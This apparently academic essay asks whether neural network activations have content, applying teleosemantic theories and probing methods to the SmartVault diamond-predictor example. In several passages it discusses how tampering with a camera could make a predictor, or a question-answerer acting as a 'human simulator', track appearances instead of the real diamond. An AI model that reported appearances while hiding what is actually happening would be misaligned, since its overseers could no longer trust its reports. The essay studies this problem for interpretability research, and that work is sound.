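Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is real selection and asks what it selects for. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so selection on its states depends on the same world they represent. A language model, by contrast, has to produce suitable text. The people who rate its answers have contact with the world, but the model receives only a number expressing their judgment of a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters'. He adds that teleosemantics gained its credibility as an account of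 animals, which have to survive in the world they represent.

He also contrasts the frog's present link to a fly with a language model's distant link to fire. If someone removes the fly, the frog's detector stops responding. Fires are among the remote causes of the model's weights, but the model receives only text about them, and he says that this causal history does not amount to causal coupling.

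To illustrate this, he imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use words such as "outside" and "heavy" differently, because going outside without a suit would kill them and everything weighs about 38% of what it did on Earth. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until developers train it on text from Mars.

The example shows that the model's states don't update by themselves when the world changes, but it doesn't show that they lack content. A frog's state keeps its content when the frog snaps at pellets, and the advice to step outside is a mistake only if it is about conditions outside. If the settlers described Mars in their question, the model's activations would depend on that description without any new training.

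The objection about coupling has less force against the SmartVault. Its predictor receives live footage, so removing the diamond can change an activation at once, as removing the fly does for the frog. But having a camera doesn't settle Cojocariu's question about what the selection was for. His opponents Coelho Mollo and Millière agree. In a 2026 summary of their argument, they say that a model that takes in images still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. They doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, has such a history. They also argue that connecting an already trained language model to a robot's body adds nothing if the outcomes of the robot's movements never change the model's weights.

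They are more optimistic about recent models that learn from images, instructions and movements together, because training can keep activations that help a robot to act successfully. But this depends largely on the loss. When a robot learns by copying recorded demonstrations, the loss compares its movements with the demonstrator's, and success affects training only because someone chose mostly successful demonstrations. If the robot is instead rewarded when the cup ends up on the shelf, the cup's actual position helps determine which weights training keeps.

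### Optimized to reflect

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposes that the meaning of something is what it has been optimized to reflect. This definition is more general and doesn't require biology. Gradient descent optimizes a language model, people designed gradient descent, and evolution produced people, but Demski sees no need to include this history in the definition.

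The definition explains an asymmetry that mutual information can't. A street map carries as much information about a city as the city carries about the map. Yet the map is about the city, not the other way round, because mapmakers change the map to fit the city. Gradient descent likewise changes the weights to fit the recordings and leaves the recordings unchanged. A thermostat's setting also comes to match the temperature of a room, but the heater changes the room to fit the setting, so the setting is more like a goal than a report.

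Lies are a difficulty for this definition. Someone who falsely says that the sun is green today hasn't chosen the words to fit the world, but the words still have a clear meaning. Demski answers that a whole society keeps its words matched to things by correcting people who misuse them and discouraging lies. An activation has no community of speakers to correct it, so training alone would have to keep it matched to what it represents. And if training optimizes an activation to reflect both a judge's belief and the fact that belief is about, the definition alone doesn't determine which one the activation means.

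### Swampman and networks without a past

The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment poses a problem for any theory that bases content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical duplicate of a living person. This duplicate, Swampman, talks and behaves as the person would, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If functions come only from selection or learning, his brain states have no functions at first, and so no content, which many people find hard to believe.

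Demski separates two senses of "optimized". Something is historically optimized if an optimizing process produced it, and structurally optimized if we would predict its form by assuming it serves a purpose. Swampman is optimized only in the second sense. But if structural optimization were enough for meaning, gas particles that briefly formed "1+1=2" by chance would also mean something. Demski thinks we can choose either sense, depending on whether we would rather deny that Swampman's thoughts have meaning or accept that the gas particles do.

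If functions depend on history, Demski is mostly content to say that Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing, since the case requires a miracle and doesn't seem important for AI safety. Papineau similarly treats teleosemantics as a scientific identity like "water is H₂O", which an imaginary liquid that merely behaves like water does not refute. Demski adds that Swampman's brain would start to correct his thoughts as soon as he looked around, so they would quickly acquire a history. James Diacoumis, a reader of Demski's essay, prefers to drop the history and require only working producers and consumers of representations, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. But he admits that without a history, it may be unclear which of several possible consumers fixes the content.

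Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the matching case for networks. Developers train one language model in the usual way, and a second model, which has never seen any data, happens to start with the same weights. The two models would answer every question identically. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the first has states about the world, because nothing in the second one's past makes some of its answers successes and others failures. Even a short period of training the second model would begin to change this.

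Such a model will not arise by chance, because the probability that random bits would match 100 billion weights of 16 bits each is 1 in 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion. Engineers do copy models all the time, however. A copied file has its values because the original had them, so it can inherit the original's functions much as offspring inherit their parents'.

In a second case, a model that has only gone through pre-training ends up by chance with the same weights as a fine-tuned one. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but none of the content that fine-tuning gave the other model. In real networks, fine-tuning might leave the weights behind an activation unchanged because they already lead to the answers that the judges prefer. If functions come from differential retention, the activation could still gain a new function, provided that fine-tuning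 would have changed those weights had they led to the wrong answers. Researchers could check that condition by reversing the judges' preferences and calculating how the weights would change.

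## What does a network trained only to predict observations represent?

Fine-tuning can connect an activation with the world because somebody judges the network's answers. Nobody judges the output of a predictor that learns only from recordings, so any functions its activations have come from contributing to forecasts. We therefore need to ask what an activation has to correspond to for a forecast to succeed.

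### What the later layers need

Millikan's theory requires a producer and a consumer. In the SmartVault's predictor, the producer is the earlier layers, which compute an activation from the footage so far and the planned actions. The consumer is the later layers, which use that activation to draw the forecast frame. If training is the right kind of selection, the later layers' function is to draw a frame that matches the one that arrives, because training kept the weights that did this.

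Suppose the later layers draw a diamond on the pedestal when the activation is on and a bare pedestal when it is off. If the recordings contain no fakes, then whenever a drawn diamond matched the frame, a diamond was in the room and the frame showed one. The activation could therefore represent either that a diamond is in the room or that the coming frame will show one. But a drawing of a diamond matches any frame that shows a diamond, whatever is in the room. The diamond's presence explains the match only if we add that the camera shows what is in front of it. The later layers also need only the image, unlike a frog, which needs food and not just a retinal image of it. Millikan's theory and Shea's preference for direct explanations therefore both favor the content "the coming frame will show a diamond".

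We need only the frame to explain why the drawing was a success, although the diamond helps to explain why the frame looked as it did. One could object that Millikan asks how past successes usually came about, and that a real diamond reflected light into the camera every time. But the lamp and the lens were also involved every time, and the activation isn't about them.

Adding recordings of fakes strengthens this conclusion if training still scores only the frames. With a fake in place, an activation that tracked the real diamond would lead the later layers to predict a bare pedestal. This error would raise the loss, and training would push the activation toward tracking the image. An owner who added examples of tampering to teach the network about real diamonds could therefore teach it to track only their appearance.

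Christiano and colleagues assume that their predictor reasons through a Bayes net of causes. They point out that if it predicts the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up somewhere in the values of the net's nodes. A network that has to forecast only one frame could learn which plans lead to which images without keeping a separate record of the tampering. Such a record is more likely if the network must also forecast later frames that the tampering affects.

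### A fake that comes down before the second frame

Suppose the predictor forecasts two frames. The diamond (D) and the fake picture (T) are each present with probability 1/2, independently, and the network can work out from the plan whether each is present. A thief takes down any fake after the first frame, so the second frame shows a diamond only if a real one is there.

| D: diamond present | T: fake picture at first | First frame shows a diamond | Second frame shows a diamond |
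|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

Consider a network that works out what the first frame will show and discards everything else. If the first frame will show a diamond, which happens in three of the four rooms, a real diamond is present in two of those three. The remaining uncertainty about the second frame is then

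−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.92 bits

If the first frame will show no diamond, neither will the second, so no uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty about the second frame is therefore 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits. A network that kept D would have no such uncertainty. The loss still depends only on frames, but a network can now lower it by preserving the difference between a diamond and a fake.

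This helps, because an activation that tracks D is off in the third row, where the diamond is gone but the first frame looks fine. The activation could still mean either "there is a diamond" or "the second frame will show a diamond", because in all four rows a diamond is present exactly when the second frame will show one. If we only want to explain the forecast of the second frame, the content about the image again does so more directly.

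The same activation can also help forecast the first frame, which shows a diamond if D or T is yes. The content "the second frame will show a diamond" explains this success only indirectly, because we must add that whatever will be visible later is already on the pedestal. The content "there is a diamond" explains both forecasts with a single addition, that the camera shows uncovered diamonds. This seems a good reason to prefer it, although it judges explanations by how unified they are, whereas Shea asks which is more direct.

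The answer also depends on where we say the consumer begins. Layers between the activation and the finished frames might combine D with T to work out what will be in front of the camera. If that is their function, they need the activation to correspond to the diamond. But this description already treats their output as being about the room. Someone who thinks the activation is about images could describe the same layers as working out how two frames will look.

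### When a planner starts to use the activation

So far, the only consumers have been the layers that draw frames. Adding the SmartVault's original planner would not change much, since it chooses plans by how highly people would rate the predicted footage, so its success depends on the footage too.

Suppose instead that developers build a planner that reads the predictor's activations directly. After each run, the owner opens the vault and rewards the planner only if the diamond is there. If the four kinds of room came up equally often, a planner that accepted every plan with a diamond in the first frame would lose the diamond in one out of three accepted plans. A planner that relied on the activation for D would never lose it. Training would therefore lead the planner to use that activation, and the diamond itself would explain the rewards. This planner is like the frog, because an image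 alone can't earn it a reward.

If the predictor's weights stay fixed, teleosemantic theories can still disagree about whether the activation gains a new content. Millikan requires the producer and consumer to have adapted to each other. Here the planner has adapted to the earlier layers, but those layers adapted only to drawing frames. Dretske's example of the animal reaching for a peanut suggests that the activation does gain a new content, since learning there gives a function to an inner state that already exists. Landau and Keren also allow functions to arise through learning, design and stabilization, provided the internal states reliably guide successful behavior. If the planner's rewards could also change the predictor's weights, the two would adapt to each other, as Millikan requires.

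A question-answerer is less helpful if people train it on labels they assign by watching footage. Without convincing fakes, such labels fit both the direct translator and the human simulator, so training might connect the question-answerer to an activation for D or to one for the first frame. In the second case, adding the question-answerer does nothing to make the predictor's states be about diamonds. Labels assigned after opening the vault would be better, as long as some of the rooms contained fakes.

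An activation with two consumers might have a different content for each, or one content that explains the success of both. "There is a diamond" could be such a content for the planner and the frame-drawing layers. Either way, adding the planner could change what the activation represents without changing how it responds to recordings, much as body parts acquire functions when an animal finds a new use for them.

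### Contents made of possible images

People who think the activations represent images can answer the two-frame argument by letting the contents include images that never occur. To see why they need to, suppose that in half the recordings someone covers the pedestal with a cloth before the second frame, and the plan shows when this will happen. The second frame then shows a diamond only if one is present and uncovered. A network could still forecast every frame correctly by using an activation for D together with one for the cloth.

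In a quarter of the recordings, the diamond is under the cloth, so the activation for D is on but the second frame shows no diamond. If the activation meant "the second frame will show a diamond", it would be false in all of these recordings, even though every forecast was right. A better proposal is that it means "the second frame would show a diamond if nothing covered the pedestal". This is true whenever the diamond is present, and it still describes what a camera would show.

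Engineers have built predictors on the same idea. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) develops a proposal that Littman, Sutton and Singh made in 2001, to describe a system's state by predicting the observable outcomes of tests one could carry out on it. The more familiar approach uses hidden states, such as whether the diamond is present, and estimates how probable each one is. *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* (2017) replaces those estimates with

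q = E[ψ | past observations]

where ψ is a list of features of future observations and q is their expected values. *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks* (2018) adds the effect of future actions and notes that such a state is defined entirely in terms of observable quantities.

In the original two-frame example, without the cloth, let ψ list whether each frame shows a diamond, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Once the network has read the plan, q can be (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 0). A model with hidden states would distinguish four rooms, but this network needs only three states to predict both frames perfectly, because a fake beside a real diamond makes no difference to either frame. The three states carry 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the four rooms. Predicting the frames well therefore doesn't require a model to have states about diamonds.

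But the designers of such a model stipulate that its states are predictions, and nobody has done this for an ordinary trained network. It is also hard to state the predictions without mentioning the room. "If nothing covered the pedestal" refers to a physical object, not an image, so one would have to replace it with a description of commands to actuators and the resulting pixels. Phenomenalists faced a similar difficulty when they tried to translate all statements about physical objects into statements about possible experiences. Such a translation may be possible for a simple vault, but it gets longer with every new way of hiding or revealing the diamond.

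### What word predictors describe

The closest equivalent for text is the view that word predictors represent facts about text. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's kind of theory to one algorithm, which Umeå University's announcement of a talk on the project identifies as Word2Vec. Published in 2013, Word2Vec gives each word an embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned by predicting which words appear near each other. It is a convenient case because it has no fine-tuning and none of the attention mechanisms that later language models use to combine information from different words.

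Mallory concludes that an embedding describes the contexts in which its word appears. On this view, the embedding for "diamond" is about the words that appear near it in texts, such as "ring" and "carat", and not about gems. The consumer's task supports this, since the algorithm that uses the embedding needs information about neighboring words and would perform just as well if people had made up everything they wrote about diamonds.

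Mallory also classifies embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that describe and direct at once. A beaver's splash, for example, both signals danger and sends other beavers under water. Embeddings also meet her conditions for iconic representation, because changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they describe, just as changes in the angle of a bee's dance do. The step from the embedding for "man" to the one for "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". On Mallory's analysis, such a pattern can be part of a systematic description of texts. He distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so his conclusion about whole embeddings doesn't automatically settle what their features represent.

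We can't assume that this result applies to the vault's predictor. Word2Vec stores one list of numbers per word and never has to track a changing situation, whereas the predictor's activations depend on a particular plan and its effects on a particular room. Larger language models are more like the predictor in this respect, because they have to continue, for example, a story in which someone has already stolen the diamond.

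### Can a text model have anything but a textual task?

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses cases where relations among a large language model's activations correspond to relations in the world, such as the similarities between colors. This correspondence might be a side effect of learning how people use words. If the ways people use color words already reflect the similarities between colors, a model that reflects how the words are used will reflect those similarities too.

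Williams therefore asks whether the model exploits the correspondence, which requires two things. Later processing has to be sensitive to the relation among the activations, and the model's success has to depend on how well that relation matches what it supposedly represents. The first requirement rules out cases like one he borrows from Shea, in which neurons differ slightly in color and their shades happen to mirror some relation in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second requirement rules out other coincidences. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's success at catching flies doesn't depend on that match.

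The requirement about success leads to an objection. A text model takes in and produces text, so its tasks seem to be textual, and only a match with facts about text could explain its success at them. Williams replies that we can describe the tasks in more than one way. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and still wrote "Warsaw". A model that answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting the next word.

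He chooses between the descriptions by looking at what training stabilized. Pre-training rewards probable words, so a probable falsehood would not count as a mistake. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks that fine-tuning on people's judgments can give a model the task of telling the truth. His argument is open to the same dispute over whether that task concerns the facts or the judges' beliefs.

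Williams thinks a model might represent the world as an intermediate step, even if its overall task is to predict text. For example, to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then adjust for the mistakes that writer would make. It could also predict the probable words directly. The same two methods are possible in the two-frame vault, where a network could work out what is in the room and then what the fake will do to the first frame, or it could learn each frame separately.

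Williams proposes an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers would adjust a model's activations so that the relations between countries and cities matched either the real capitals or the words that most often occur together. The two differ for Australia if "Sydney" appears with the country's name more often than "Canberra", the capital, as it may. If the model uses real geography as a step in making predictions, moving its activations toward the real capitals should improve those predictions more than moving them toward the common word pairings. For a model that has only been pre-trained, researchers should score predictions against what people actually write, even when it is false.

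A similar experiment on the vault's predictor could show that its forecast of the second frame improves more when an activation matches the diamond than when it matches the first frame. Williams notes that his test works only where the rival structures differ, so the experiment could not separate the diamond from the second frame if the two always agree. The cloth would make them differ, but the experiment still could not separate the diamond from the image that an uncovered pedestal would produce, because those two would always agree.

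### The hidden cause of the pattern

In *On thinking of kinds*, Ryder (2006) offers a theory of the brain that would favor the diamond. It uses the SINBAD hypothesis ("Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites") about how the most common neurons in the cerebral cortex learn. Each of these neurons receives signals through several branching dendrites. According to the hypothesis, each main dendrite adjusts its connections until it consistently contributes as much to the neuron's output as the others do.

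The dendrites receive different signals, so they can match consistently only if those signals are related. If one dendrite responded to green balls and another to whistles, they would sometimes match by chance but soon stop. If one comes to respond to beaks and another to feathers, they will keep matching, because birds have both. The cell then responds to birds, which Ryder calls the source of the correlation. He argues that the cell is about birds because birds explain how its dendrites came to match.

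To explain where the cell's function comes from, Ryder imagines a machine that takes in any object, makes a mold of it, shrinks the mold and produces a small model. If the machine takes in the aeroplane *Spirit of St. Louis*, it produces a model of that aeroplane, even if nobody planned it. If a part of the machine falls off and leaves a lump on the model, the model misrepresents the aeroplane. In the same way, evolution built the cortex to model whatever sources of correlation it encounters, and each cell's history determines which source it models. A dog may set off a cell that is learning to respond to cats, and may even change its connections in the wrong direction. The cell is still about cats if cats explain the matching it eventually achieves.

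This theory suits a predictor in one important way because it allows new contents to arise from observation without rewards. In recordings without fakes, a glint from one angle, a glint from another and a small shadow occur together because a diamond is there. The frame contains these features but doesn't explain why they occur together. So if the theory applies to the predictor, an activation that training tuned to this pattern is about the diamond, even though the later layers needed only an image.

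But if diamonds and lasting fakes both produced the pattern during training, both would help explain why the activation succeeded, and Ryder would call the representation equivocal. In the two-frame recordings, though, only diamonds explain successful forecasts of a diamond in the second frame, so an activation that training kept because it helped make those forecasts could represent diamonds alone.

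It is less clear that Ryder's theory applies to the predictor. Ryder describes a machine that makes a model of an aeroplane by copying its shape. Even if the model happened to have the aeroplane's pattern of density, it wouldn't represent density, because the machine works by copying shape. For the theory to apply to the predictor, tracking hidden causes must be part of how the network is supposed to work, not a by-product of lowering the loss. Ryder argues that evolution favored the SINBAD mechanism because a single source of correlation gives a cell many kinds of evidence and lets it fill in missing information. Engineers might likewise keep network designs that forecast unfamiliar recordings well, and some designs may do so because they track hidden causes. But engineers would presumably also keep a design that forecast equally well without tracking them.

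### Where correction is heading

Ryder's theory, like most teleosemantic theories, explains a representation's content by its past. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, instead explains it by how learning would change the representation in the future. He developed the theory for animals that learn from their own prediction errors, and illustrates it with a model of the hippocampus in which a network predicts its own next input. The vault's predictor learns in much the same way.

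On Buckner's theory, a representation's content is the property that error correction in its environment would most likely revise it to indicate better, if it is revised at all. This property can differ from the cluster of features it currently indicates. An animal might mistake a plastic decoy for a duck and expect quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it can give more weight to quacking next time. It can correct itself without a teacher who knows what the representation is about, by comparing its expectations with what it sees and hears. If such corrections would make the representation better at indicating ducks, it was already about ducks when the decoy set it off.

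In the two-frame vault, a network halfway through training might have a single activation that tracks the first frame. When this activation is on, the network's forecast of a diamond in the second frame is wrong a third of the time. Training may therefore revise the activation to track the diamond, and if this is the most likely outcome, Buckner's theory says the activation is already about the diamond. But the network must still forecast the first frame, so the activation might instead split into one for the diamond and one for the image. Buckner allows for such splits when a representation lies midway between two stable solutions.

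His theory also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven can see them. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) trained ravens to look through a peephole to find out where food was hidden, and then steal it. Later, when the ravens hid their own food near an open peephole and heard recordings of other ravens, they behaved as if watched, although no other raven was visible. Buckner takes this as evidence that their representation was about seeing and not just about the direction of another bird's gaze, because it could come to respond to a new sign of being seen, the open peephole. Researchers could similarly give the predictor readings from a scale under the pedestal, continue its training, and check whether the activation comes to respond to them as a sign of the diamond.

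Buckner's theory rules out contents that an agent could never learn to track better, even with strong evidence of its mistakes. A frog that would go on snapping at pellets forever has no content about flies in this sense. Similarly, if a fake never led to a surprising frame, the predictor would make no error that could lead it to revise its activation, so the activation could not have a content that excluded the fake.

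Developers usually stop changing a network's weights before they release it. If content requires an ability to learn from errors, the predictor may then lose this kind of content, although it goes on making the same forecasts. We could ask what would happen if training resumed, but the answer would depend on the new recordings. Recordings from a vault where thieves always remove their fakes might train the activation to track the diamond, while recordings from a vault where the fakes stay up would train it to track whatever diamonds and fakes have in common. On Ryder's theory, moving the network from one vault to the other would not change what its activation is about unless the network learned something new.

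### Could there be no single answer?

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews several studies in which next-word predictors developed internal structures that work as models of the world. But more than one description of the world may fit such a structure. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) notes that the same sequence of observations is compatible with several hidden structures.

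In the two-frame vault, for example, a network could forecast both frames by sorting rooms into "a diamond", "only a fake" and "neither", or into "something bright that stays", "something bright that soon goes" and "nothing bright". Both sets of categories group the rooms in the same way and lead to the same forecasts, so the loss is the same. One might conclude that the activations have no determinate content and that people choose a description because it is useful to them.

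Some errors can still be determinate on this conclusion. Suppose noise turns on the activation for D when the pedestal is empty and will stay empty. The activation is mistaken whether it means that there is a diamond, that something bright will stay, or that the second frame will show a diamond. More varied recordings would also rule out some candidate meanings. If the recordings showed people cutting glass with diamonds, for instance, the network could no longer forecast well by representing only "something bright that stays".

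## If a linear probe can read a property off, does the network represent it?

In the vault examples so far, we stipulated what each activation tracks. In a trained network, researchers have to find this out, usually from thousands of activations at once. The standard tool is a probe, a small separate model they train to predict a property of the input from the network's activations.

### How a probe works

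Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, describe software that automates the procedure. For a yes-or-no property, the simplest choice is a logistic probe, which computes

P(yes | h) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

A linear probe adds a constant b to the weighted sum w · h, where h is the list of activations at one layer and w contains one weight for each activation. The probe classifies an input as having the property when the total is above zero. To train it, researchers run the network on inputs with known labels and adjust w and b, but not the network's own weights, to reduce the average of −log P(correct label). If the probe classifies inputs accurately, the property is linearly decodable at that layer.

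A probe has to be tested on inputs it wasn't trained on, because a logistic probe on n activations can usually fit any labels for n + 1 inputs. Its accuracy also depends on which test inputs researchers choose. Suppose the diamond is present half the time, fake pictures of it appear independently in 1% of recordings, and the network contains only an image-tracker, an activation that is on whenever a recording shows a diamond. A probe that answers "diamond" whenever this activation is on will be wrong only when there is a fake and no diamond, which happens in 0.5% of recordings. Its accuracy will therefore be 99.5%, even though the activation tracks only the image. If fakes were present half the time, its accuracy would be 75%.

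### When the probe does the work

A high score can also come from what the probe has learned rather than from how the network has organised its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using ELMo, a language model that computes activations for each word in a sentence. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each distinct word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

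| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels.

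*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity misleads. One type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective in the study, although another test suggested it was the most selective. The study questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps a probe predict random labels. They contain the identity of each word, which determines its label.

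Selectivity would not help the vault's owner much either. A probe on the single image-tracker can't memorise random labels for thousands of recordings, so it would score about 50% on those labels and 99.5% on the diamond. The probe would be very selective even though a fake would also turn the activation on.

A more specific control would shuffle the labels only among examples that share the feature a probe might be exploiting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning recover the answer when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes outperformed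 their shuffled counterparts. For the vault, researchers could shuffle the diamond labels among recordings in which the camera shows the same thing. If a probe did no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it would be detecting only what the image shows.

### Untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through layers with random weights. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. The random layers change the embeddings but keep the information that identifies each word, and because most words have one usual part of speech, a probe that can recognise the word will usually label it correctly.

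The two networks differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained layer. This suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words. Training also made more difference on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Probes scored 79.9% on the random layers, and 84.5% and 89.7% on the two trained layers.

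On most teleosemantic theories, layers with random weights have no content, because nothing selected those weights. A probe can still read parts of speech off them, so on those theories decodability isn't sufficient for representation. A defender of probes could count only how much better a probe does on a trained network than on an untrained one, but training can also leave a network with information it doesn't need.

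### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks they used only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present in a separate set of sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences.

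Most of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When similar networks started with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the probe still reached 63.1% on networks that started with random embeddings and saw only the past tense, so the pretrained embeddings were not the whole explanation.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still tell, much more often than chance, whether a string contained a c. Networks with fewer activations did the task equally well but gave the probe less information about c, which suggests that irrelevant information remains when a network has spare capacity.

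On Shea's theory, a correlation like this is not content, because it doesn't help explain how the network performs its task. Ravichander and colleagues similarly conclude that probing can't show which information a network relies on, but they think probing is still useful when people plan to use the activations for something else. For example, an activation that tracks the diamond would be valuable to the owner who attaches a question-answerer to the vault's predictor, even if the predictor never used that activation.

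### Information that a limited reader can use

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the mere presence of information in activations is trivial. Let S be a sentence, R the activations that a language model computes for it, and T a grammatical property. By the data-processing inequality, R can't carry more information about T than S does. But if every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle work out S from R, so R can't carry less information either. Researchers therefore know that I(T; R) = I(T; S) before they train a probe. By the same argument, if every recording of the vault produces different activations, those activations hold exactly as much information about the diamond as the recording does.

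Pimentel and colleagues also reject the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's average loss gives a lower limit on the mutual information,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (average loss in bits)

and a more accurate probe gives a closer estimate. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of learning any language.

Pimentel and colleagues used probes to compare the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. The probes found more information about parts of speech in BERT's activations than in fastText's numbers in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in Turkish they found 0.13 bits less. The probes must have missed some of the information in BERT's activations, which can't contain less than fastText's numbers because one could recover the word from them and look up its fastText numbers. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend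 that researchers find a way to define how easy information is to extract.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that probing is meant to measure how much information a probe with limited abilities can extract, and was never meant to estimate mutual information. If we gave each sentence its own whole number, the numbers would contain all the information in the sentences, but such a probe could barely use them to find nouns.

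Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already defined this quantity. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules available to the reader, each of which turns x into probabilities for the possible values of Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any of these rules can achieve:

H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

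If H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest loss without seeing X, the usable information, or 𝒱-information, that X gives about Y is

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

When 𝒱 includes every possible rule, this equals mutual information. When 𝒱 contains only logistic probes, researchers can estimate it from a probe's loss.

A camera that uses a one-time pad, the cipher in Varma's example, shows the difference. It encrypts a bit D and sends the message M = D ⊕ K, where a fair coin sets the key K to 0 or 1 for each recording. The network receives M and K, and a later activation B is 1 only when both are 1.

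| M: message | K: key | B: both | D: diamond present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the diamond is present half the time, M and K together share 1 bit with D, because they determine it. But they give a logistic probe no usable information. A positive weight on M helps in the second row and hurts in the fourth, so the probe can do no better than answer 50% every time. With B available, D = M + K − 2B, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The later layer adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes the existing information usable, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to usable information.

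This matters for covariation theories, which had trouble because an activation always shares at least as much mutual information with the full sensory record as with the diamond. Usable information doesn't always follow this pattern. Suppose an activation equals D exactly. Someone who used it to guess M and K separately would gain nothing, since each would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1. For them, the activation carries 1 usable bit about the diamond and none about the sensory record. But measuring usable information doesn't solve the problem for an ordinary camera, where a logistic probe can still extract more information about the image than about the diamond from the image-tracker if there are any fakes.

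Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing measures what an activation adds to information we already have (the baseline). They train one probe on the baseline and the activation together and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the second score from the first. In the vault, the baseline could be whether the camera shows a diamond. With fakes present half the time, an activation that tracks the image would add nothing to this baseline, whereas one that tracks the diamond would add 0.69 bits.

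### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about brains. Many train classifiers on patterns in brain scans and treat whatever the classifiers can predict as something the brain represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the underlying assumption, that decoding information from a pattern of neural activity gives strong evidence about what the pattern represents, the decoder's dictum. They think it is false, mainly because researchers rarely know which information a classifier has used.

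Their first example is the primary visual cortex, V1. A classifier can identify the tilt of a striped pattern from a scan of the viewer's V1. Neurons in V1 do encode orientation, so the dictum seems right here. But the neurons that prefer a given orientation sit in columns too narrow for an ordinary scan to separate. The classifier may rely on an uneven sampling of these columns, on a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the pattern.

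In their second example, the dictum identifies the wrong brain region. Classifiers decode motion better from V1 than from MT+, even though most MT+ cells encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The decoding works because a systematic rule connects the two number systems, even though they are different schemes. In recordings without fakes, a systematic rule also connects the diamond with its image.

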